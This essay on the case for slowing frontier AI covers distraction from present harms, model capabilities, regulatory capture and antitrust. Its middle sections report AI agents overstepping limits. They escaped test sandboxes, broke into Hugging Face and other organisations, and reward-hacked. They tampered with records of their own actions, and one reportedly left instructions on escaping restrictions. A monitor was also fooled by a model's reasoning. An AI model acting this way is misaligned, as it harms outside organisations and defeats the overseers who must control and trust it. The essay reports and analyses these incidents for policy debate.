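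They do not single out one premise as the weakest. They find the effects claimed in the first premise largely unsupported, and say the evidence on politicians contradicts it. They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention is not always zero-sum. Someone who starts by worrying about extinction may go on to think about fraud or cyberattacks as well. They point to Google searches for AI-ethics topics, which held steady or grew, and to continued funding for AI-ethics organisations. But they accept that some distraction could occur in practice. For instance, someone worried about today's models may prioritise removing prejudice from training data, which may be nearly useless to someone worried about losing control of a future model.

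Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the points about investment and executives are still good. Uuk and his co-authors are less convincing when they move from suggesting other explanations to doubting that the warnings contributed at all. ChatGPT surely caused most of the boom, but executives who said their product might be powerful enough to end the world could still have added to it. The California example also leaves out the months that legislators, their staff and lobbyists had already spent on the bill when Newsom vetoed it.

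### Who gets legislators' time

The critics' best answer to Hoes and Gilardi is that surveys measure the opinions of people who do not write laws, and a company can lobby successfully without changing voters' minds. A committee hearing has room for only a few witnesses, so when the head of an AI company testifies about extinction, a content moderator or a civil-rights lawyer may not get to testify that day. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how warnings of catastrophe affect official agendas, funding and the choice of experts.

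Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies use warnings of catastrophe to draw attention from present harms. The article compares them to tobacco firms, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI firms, on this account, talk about a bigger harm in the future. The main example is the European Union. The European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement almost word for word, then praised the voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

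The order of events fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. European governments had also grown afraid of falling behind the United States and China, which is reason enough to loosen rules on business. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, a year after the extinction statement, with obligations for AI used in hiring, credit and policing. In Britain, the House of Lords sided with the critics, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

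The broadest evidence on governments' priorities comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a language model to classify about 1,000 laws, bills, standards and similar documents, mostly American, collected by March 2026. The most widely covered risks include security flaws, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered include environmental harm, the concentration of power and the economic devaluation of human work, three of the critics' central concerns. But the critics also care about privacy and transparency, and there is no sign that extinction has displaced all other concerns. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its model tends to overstate what documents cover. The map also does not track changes over time, so environmental harm may have been just as neglected before anyone in government discussed extinction.

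Shifts in a single politician's focus are no easier to interpret. A critic can say that Senator Sanders drifted from data centres and jobs to superintelligence in 2026, but nobody knows whether he would otherwise have spent September on another jobs bill. California addressed both kinds of harm in 2025, when Governor Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and another, meant partly to protect children, on companion chatbots.

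Much of the data that could settle this part of the question is public. Researchers could classify every witness at AI hearings since 2020 by employer and subject, then check whether fewer people testified about discrimination or working conditions after May 2023, in absolute number and not just as a share of witnesses. They could do the same with lobbying disclosures. American states offer something close to a natural experiment, because some legislatures have spent long periods on catastrophic-risk bills and others have ignored the subject. If states that took up catastrophic risk then passed fewer laws on discrimination, deepfakes and surveillance than otherwise similar states, that would support the critics' claim.

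## Whether the systems are capable and dangerous enough to justify a halt

Whether warnings of catastrophe deserve legislators' time depends on whether they are true. Supporters of a halt argue that AI systems are highly capable, that they sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and that the combination could end in catastrophe. Each claim needs its own evidence, though people tend to accept or reject them together. A system could prove theorems without ever acting against its developers' intentions, and one that does act against them could be too weak, or too easy to switch off, to hurt many people.

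### What the systems can do

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2 failed to complete the phrase "three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that such problems were beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year, added two-digit numbers almost without error. *Stochastic Parrots* (2021) did not list tasks that language models would never manage. By 2023 many critics, including Sarah Myers West, were complaining that companies exaggerated what their products could do.

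Events since then have weakened both arguments. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. People can therefore know the proof is correct without trusting OpenAI or deciding what the models understand. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

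AI also does a measurable share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By mid-November 2026, experts had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of such vulnerabilities, so the danger has grown less than the number recorded.

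The prediction that text predictors could not do arithmetic was wrong, and companies' claims about mathematics and programming can no longer be dismissed as exaggeration. Some critics have adjusted their arguments. In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, the writer Eryk Salvaggio accepts that models are "no longer limited to parroting patterns derived from training data", because developers now also train them on problems with checkable answers, but still calls the result parroting. Used this way, the word describes how the models work without implying any limit on what they can do.

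Two other criticisms have held up well. The first is that companies still control most of the evidence. OpenAI graded its own research agents, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so outsiders cannot check many of the insiders' warnings. Bender and Hanna (2026) raised the second on their podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, where they drew attention to the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's statement that OpenAI had tried to take credit for his work. That is a serious complaint about credit, though it doesn't make any proof wrong.

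The models also remain unreliable in ordinary use. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of those two-to-four-hour research tasks, and their success rate was only 25% at writing the code that serves models to customers. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that, in a test of seven chatbots before the November elections, 14% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. These failures are weak evidence of safety, because an agent that answers voters' questions badly may still be very good at breaking into computers.

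### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected any OpenAI data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found evidence that the system was OpenAI's own software.

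OpenAI was testing the software on ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

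OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on a shared internal system, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared system. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

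Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 server processes at Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and copied private data and four private code repositories. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face had found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI blamed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Training had also encouraged cheating, because the grading software sometimes rewarded a model for reaching a right answer by an unintended route, which made it more likely to cheat again. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI found that it had become more common over the training runs that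 produced the research model.

Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the groups identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI described the agents as looking for the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Some agents altered records of their own actions for the same reason. OpenAI acknowledged the tampering but found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

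OpenAI limited the outside study to the week of 7 to 13 July, and its own report leaves out the instructions it gave the agents. Without the exact instructions, outsiders can't judge how far the agents strayed from them.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access.

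| Model | What happened | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's; downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
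| Unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped on concluding that they were real | Checked whether the internet was real but misread the evidence |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | No more severe than the others, on a preliminary look |

Anthropic at first thought these were mainly operational failures, since the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It changed its mind in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.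 One of its automated monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Its incidents were therefore less alarming than OpenAI's in some ways, though both companies' incidents harmed outsiders.

### Loss of control or negligence

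Many people who want a halt saw the Hugging Face attack as the loss of control they had been predicting. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that nobody had intended or supervised the attack, and that society doesn't know how to make such agents fully safe. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligence.

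Critics of the industry blamed the OpenAI cyber incident on the company's carelessness. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that Timnit Gebru called OpenAI's announcement a "masterclass in branding and marketing". She objected that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that basic engineering would have prevented the incident and that talk of autonomy lets OpenAI escape responsibility. Bender and Hanna wrote that OpenAI's "products caused" the incident, and criticised news outlets for helping Sam Altman claim that the singularity had arrived.

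Negligence is a good explanation of how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them. OpenAI ignored or misread warnings for about two months. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that reading the agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* thought the attack was noisy, used old techniques and should have been stopped. The law professor Kate Klonick concludes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". That slightly overstates the role of negligence, since the agents also used flaws that OpenAI and its software supplier had not known about. A careful company would have noticed the escape much sooner, but might not have prevented it.

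Negligence does not explain why the agents attacked anyone once they were out, since an ordinary program connected to the internet by mistake does nothing with the connection. The hacking exercise can't be the whole explanation either. On 8 May an agent asked only to fill in a spreadsheet tried to break through its restrictions because it couldn't open some linked files. Another, asked only to set the time of a social media post, took control of the machine it was running on to do so.

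According to Common Dreams, Khlaaf said on X that this behaviour came from "faulty reward functions" and that people were mistaking it for autonomy. But a reward function that teaches a model something its developers didn't intend is a standard example of what safety researchers call misalignment, so on this point the two sides mostly disagree about terminology. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. The investigators' reports support that view.

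The two sides disagree about whether ordinary engineering is enough. Anthropic partly agrees with Khlaaf, and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. Isolation is a good solution for tests, but customers buy agents to work online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges an August report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately put it online.

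Commercial products have other protections. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that its usual instructions and software can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. If an unprotected agent attacked outside systems in one out of ten impossible tasks, for example, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 1,000 attacks in a million such tasks. Most customers' tasks are neither impossible nor about hacking, so the real rate should be far lower, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

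### Whether negligence is a reason to stop

Negligence can justify a halt on AI work without proof that the systems have minds of their own, just as an aviation authority can ground an airline for skipping maintenance. Some pause supporters already argue this way. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared the incident to a chemical leaking from its container into a neighbourhood, after which people would demand accountability rather than admire the chemical.

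A halt for negligence would normally apply to one company and one activity, and would end once inspectors were satisfied. OpenAI imposed something like this on itself when it stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Its earlier promise to halt development covers any model with a "critical" level of hacking ability, and according to Platformer this one probably qualified. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the wording was too vague to be sure, because it requires the model to find flaws "of all severity levels". An outside inspector with a clear standard could have determined whether the model qualified.

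Klonick prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits, liability and security standards to powers designed for machines that go rogue. Klonick notes that most AI rules do not cover models that companies use only internally, and this incident began with such a model. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require large developers to build a way to shut down their systems. A switch would not have helped in the days after the break-in, because nobody at OpenAI knew that a system needed to be shut down.

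Gebru had expected somebody to go to prison, but letting a dangerous system loose through negligence or recklessness may not be a crime in Britain. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the main British hacking offence requires a person to intend unauthorised access.

The argument for a wider halt is stronger if carelessness is common across the industry. CNN and The Indian Express have reported that models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests. If competition pushes every developer to be careless, punishing one will not fix the others. Someone who does not fear superintelligence could then reasonably want all frontier training to stop until inspectors are in place. A permanent ban would be harder to justify this way, because companies can learn to be careful.

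### From misconduct to catastrophe

Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had asked for, and their developer did not find out for a week. This went well beyond what most sceptics expected, but it was still far from a threat to everyone's survival. According to both companies, the agents were trying to complete or cheat on their assigned tasks, not pursuing power for its own sake. OpenAI had reported shutting down all work on the research model's family by 23 July, but it found one more version running six days later.

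In a more worrying report, quoted by Platformer, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that an OpenAI agent had left instructions, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions. Reuters couldn't establish whether this was connected to the Hugging Face attack. To cause a catastrophe, agents would also have to keep themselves running despite efforts to stop them and find a means of mass harm. Supporters of a halt reply that it isn't safe to wait until agents do these things.

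Experts' estimates of the danger vary widely, partly because they answer different questions.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Catastrophe caused by AI | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |
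| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Median 62% |
| Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | The same event | Median 70% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats the 2023 figures, which show how divided researchers were about existential risk from AI. Half of them put the risk at 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27.4% for the mean to reach 16.2%. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the average answer was 50.5%.

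The last two rows come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that closed before either company had disclosed its incidents. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, thought a major accident or attack slightly more likely than the experts did. But superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment differ by a factor of about ten, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The paper also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than those of human experts. This agreement proves little, since the models learned from much the same human writing.

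The incidents should raise most people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe without bringing those estimates much closer together. If such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, they double the odds of catastrophe. Someone who started at 10% should then move to about 18%, and someone who started at 1% to about 2%. People who had already predicted this behaviour should change their estimates less than people who had ruled it out.

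The publicity a warning receives is a poor guide to whether AI systems are capable and dangerous enough to justify a halt. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views, while a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that Coxon's warning spread partly because the public had already turned against data centres, which would not make it more credible than Leike's.

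A halt also has to make AI safer by the time it ends, and Anthropic's investigation gives some reason to hope that it could. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Adding more safety training also reduced the biased reasoning. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the systems were simulated, so the test may be weak evidence of how they would behave in the real world. Anthropic never found a root cause, and its pre-release tests had not indicated a risk of misconduct this serious.

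## Whether a slowdown would restrain the AI companies or protect them

Even people who think the danger justifies a slowdown may not want AI companies to design it. They fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. American trucking is a textbook case. From 1935 truckers needed a federal licence, which existing companies got almost automatically, while newcomers had to prove that the public needed them. Established companies defended the system until Congress dismantled most of it in 1980.

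### How a slowdown could help the leaders

A freeze that stops every developer at its current level would do much the same for AI. The company in the lead when the freeze began would stay there without having to spend billions on its next model. The court order that Public Citizen wants would have this effect among the five defendants, since it would bar each of them from going beyond its own best system.

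A ceiling at the same level for every company protects the leader less. Under the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, OpenAI would have had to stay at GPT-4 while its rivals caught up. But a ceiling below the level of existing models protects the companies that built them if those companies may keep using them, as they could under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A start-up could adapt a large model that is free to download but would struggle to match the best private ones.

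Milder rules can also favour big companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose audits and security cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, and a start-up with sales of $40 million would spend half. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, makes this complaint about rules that the largest laboratories help to write. Developers of open models cannot monitor users or recall a model after release, so a rule that required either would in effect ban open models.

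According to Lawfare, Amodei repeatedly argues that rules should spare smaller companies. Anthropic says it wants to slow only the best models while challengers remain free to catch up. This would narrow the leading companies' advantage, but a start-up would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

Companies that slow down together could also become a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit supply or fix prices. They would have to discuss their plans regularly and catch anyone who cheated, as price-fixers do. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

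### A joint pause under antitrust law

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement whatever the justification, and these normally include agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors not to develop and release products.

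Safety may not be a defence even if a court does weigh the benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, cheap engineering endangers the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company would still risk years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who would not be bound by a promise from the federal government.

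| Form of pause | Antitrust risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals carry on |
| Each company contracts separately with a common auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate, since the contracts together work much like an agreement | Stronger, if the auditor can check compliance |
| Companies sign an agreement with one another | High; a court may condemn it automatically | Strong, if they can verify it |
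| A law makes developers stop at set thresholds | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Strong within that country |

Felstead points out that the features which make a private pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their case rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly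 took a legal risk and that the slowdown may harm paying subscribers, as AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. They do not say that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies reached an agreement. On 16 September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody had said which upcoming model the slowdown would delay. This is embarrassing for the companies' leaders, but it helps their lawyers argue that there was no agreement.

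Companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Some senators nevertheless tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

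Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. For instance, a company can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says in a "business review letter" whether it intends to sue. The letter would reassure companies that want to share safety research, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing. Anthropic had already asked regulators for guidance by November 2025, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), so its 2026 flotation was not the only reason for the request.

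### What the 2023 signatories did next

Critics of the 2023 letter were most suspicious of Elon Musk, with good reason. He had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared. In April he said he would build a rival to ChatGPT, and in November xAI released its chatbot, Grok. In 2024 the company built one of the world's largest AI data centres, in Memphis. The first Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk could have released it without breaking the pause he had called for, which would have held OpenAI back while he caught up.

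Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, also signed, and within a month his company released a language model that was also far below the letter's limit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, signed although he had led Anthropic's first large funding round. But most of the signatories, including academics such as Stuart Russell, had no AI company to protect, and Musk's motives are little evidence of theirs.

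Licensing looked like a clearer case of regulatory capture. In May 2023 Sam Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. Sarah Myers West, quoted by the AI Now Institute, feared "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise" in which licensed companies carry on as usual and "don't face any real liability when these systems go wrong".

Her prediction remains untested, because Congress never created the licence. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework that September, but it did not become law, and President Biden's order required only reports. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". OpenAI gave up on licences too easily to have probably wanted them as a way to shut out competitors. More likely, Altman was willing to accept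 a licence while Congress seemed ready to impose something, and stopped when it no longer did.

### Anthropic's warnings and its flotation

Hahn points out in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that Anthropic filed confidentially to go public only days before it published its June 2026 essay on slowing down. Hahn does not consider this disqualifying but warns against building rules around the preferences of the leading companies. Amodei's September essay appeared while the company was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

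The timing is suspicious but hard to interpret. Investors can take a warning that AI may soon design its own successors as a sign that the product is extraordinarily powerful. On the other hand, few companies announce before a share sale that they intend to hold their product back. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, quotes Amodei's comparison with a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200, and chooses 90, which is still 50% faster than before. Investors were not put off, and valued the company at $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading.

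*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. If every developer slowed its research, Anthropic could use more of that capacity to serve customers, with less fear that a rival would release something better. But it may need steadily better models to attract enough customers to pay for the leases, in which case a long halt would hurt it badly.

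David Sacks had a point when he told the companies to slow down by themselves, since the law allows each of them to do so alone. But they have mostly kept going, which is weak evidence of bad faith because a company that sincerely feared a less careful rival would keep going too. A better test of good faith is whether a company accepts burdens that its competitors avoid.

### Steps that cost the companies money

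OpenAI has accepted some delays. *Will Anthropic slow down* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold in August 2026 while the company studied signs of misalignment. Its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. So OpenAI held back at least one frontier model after TechRadar's complaint, while its competitors kept selling theirs. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful, since its agents had just broken into another company, but regulatory capture does not explain a delay that helps its rivals.

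The 1,200 employee signatures on the July statement are less useful evidence. Many of the signers own shares in their companies, but they acted against their financial interest only if a slowdown would make those shares less valuable, which is the point in dispute. The statement also did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI researcher who endorsed the ban on superintelligence, took a clearer risk with his employer's business.

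The leading companies are not asking for a strict halt, as they would be expected to if it protected them. Amodei calls stopping undesirable, and the industry has resisted much milder controls. When the Trump administration proposed a vetting system for AI models in 2026, some companies wished for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). This resistance is good evidence that binding limits would hurt them. The limits they propose themselves could still protect them, by being weak enough for them to tolerate but expensive for a newcomer. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that Anthropic has watered down bills in the past and asks for much less than Amodei's warnings would justify.

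### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, spent about $24 million in 2024. Chen estimates AI lobbying in 2026 at $1.2 billion. That would be more than a quarter of all federal lobbying spending in 2024, so the figure probably includes the entire lobbying budget of any organisation that lobbied on AI at all.

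Campaign spending is better evidence of what the companies want. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Google and Meta put $10 million into another fund, which supports "pragmatic" candidates for California's legislature, Transformer reports. Meta also spent $6.4 million in two months on advertisements that promoted data centres as a source of jobs.

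The largest sums from the AI industry have gone towards preventing regulation, and a company that expected strict rules to shut out its rivals would have little reason to pay for that. Anthropic is the main exception. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, though critics can call that an investment in rules Anthropic already follows.

### Who should set and enforce the limits

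A law that bound every developer would remove most of the antitrust problem and stop companies from choosing their own terms. Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading firms from competition. Congress could do this by setting a common ceiling, which would let smaller companies catch up, and public criteria for raising it. Companies would still lobby over the details, but they would have to do so openly.

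Whoever enforces the law also has to be independent of the companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators would work in a company's offices, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators paid a fifth of an employee's salary would sooner or later apply for a job at the company, while those paid a similar salary by the company's investors would have little reason to find fault. Karpf compares them to the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who approved Enron's books while earning large fees from it. A government could charge AI companies a levy and appoint the evaluators itself. American national banks already pay fees that fund their federal supervisor, but they cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

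Liability is harder for companies to capture because judges and juries apply it case by case. Sacks and Myers West, who agree on little else, both object to an approval process that would replace it. According to Constantin, the European Union will apply strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, without having to show that its maker was careless. But large companies can afford better lawyers than their victims, and damages come too late to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

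Public ownership would remove the shareholders. But the government would then supervise itself, and it may want powerful AI as much as any company does. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs because critics thought the commission was neglecting safety.

In August 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, proposed a global public consultation in three stages in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. First, AI models would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do, and would draft a set of principles within months. People would then debate the draft online. Finally, national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

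Members of a citizens' assembly are usually chosen by lottery. They do not have to raise campaign money or win re-election, which makes them harder to lobby than legislators. An assembly could also measure public buy-in, which the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence made a condition for lifting the ban.

The first stage is the most open to capture, because the AI companies would run the consultation using their own models. Landemore admits that the result would have limited legitimacy and that a few laboratories would control the models. If several models argued with each other, there would be a better record of how they reached the draft, but the laboratories would still own them all. Anthropic took part in a similar exercise in 2023, when about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a model that was less biased in some respects. Yet a small internal team, with some outside experts,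 wrote the principles the company published for Claude in January 2026.

Landemore's principles would not be legally binding. She compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face consequences for ignoring. Experience with national citizens' assemblies suggests that non-binding principles may be too weak to restrain a powerful industry. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because voters decided the question in a binding referendum in 2018.

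## Opposing corporate harms while opposing a slowdown

Critics of the AI companies distrust a slowdown partly because they fear regulatory capture. Supporters of a halt still find this position puzzling, because the critics accuse the companies of underpaying workers, copying books and using too much electricity, and a company that builds fewer models should do less of all three.

### The charge of inconsistency

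Set out as an argument, the complaint has four premises:

1. AI companies are harming people now.
2. Developing larger models, and developing them faster, adds to the harm.
3. A slowdown would reduce it.
4. Anyone who opposes a harm should support a policy that reduces it.

If all four are true, the companies' critics should support a slowdown.

The fourth premise is too strong. Someone can hate traffic deaths and still vote against a six-month halt on designing faster cars, because the old cars would stay on the road and legislators could spend their time on speed limits instead. The premise is hard to deny if it also requires that the policy do more good than harm and not displace a better one.

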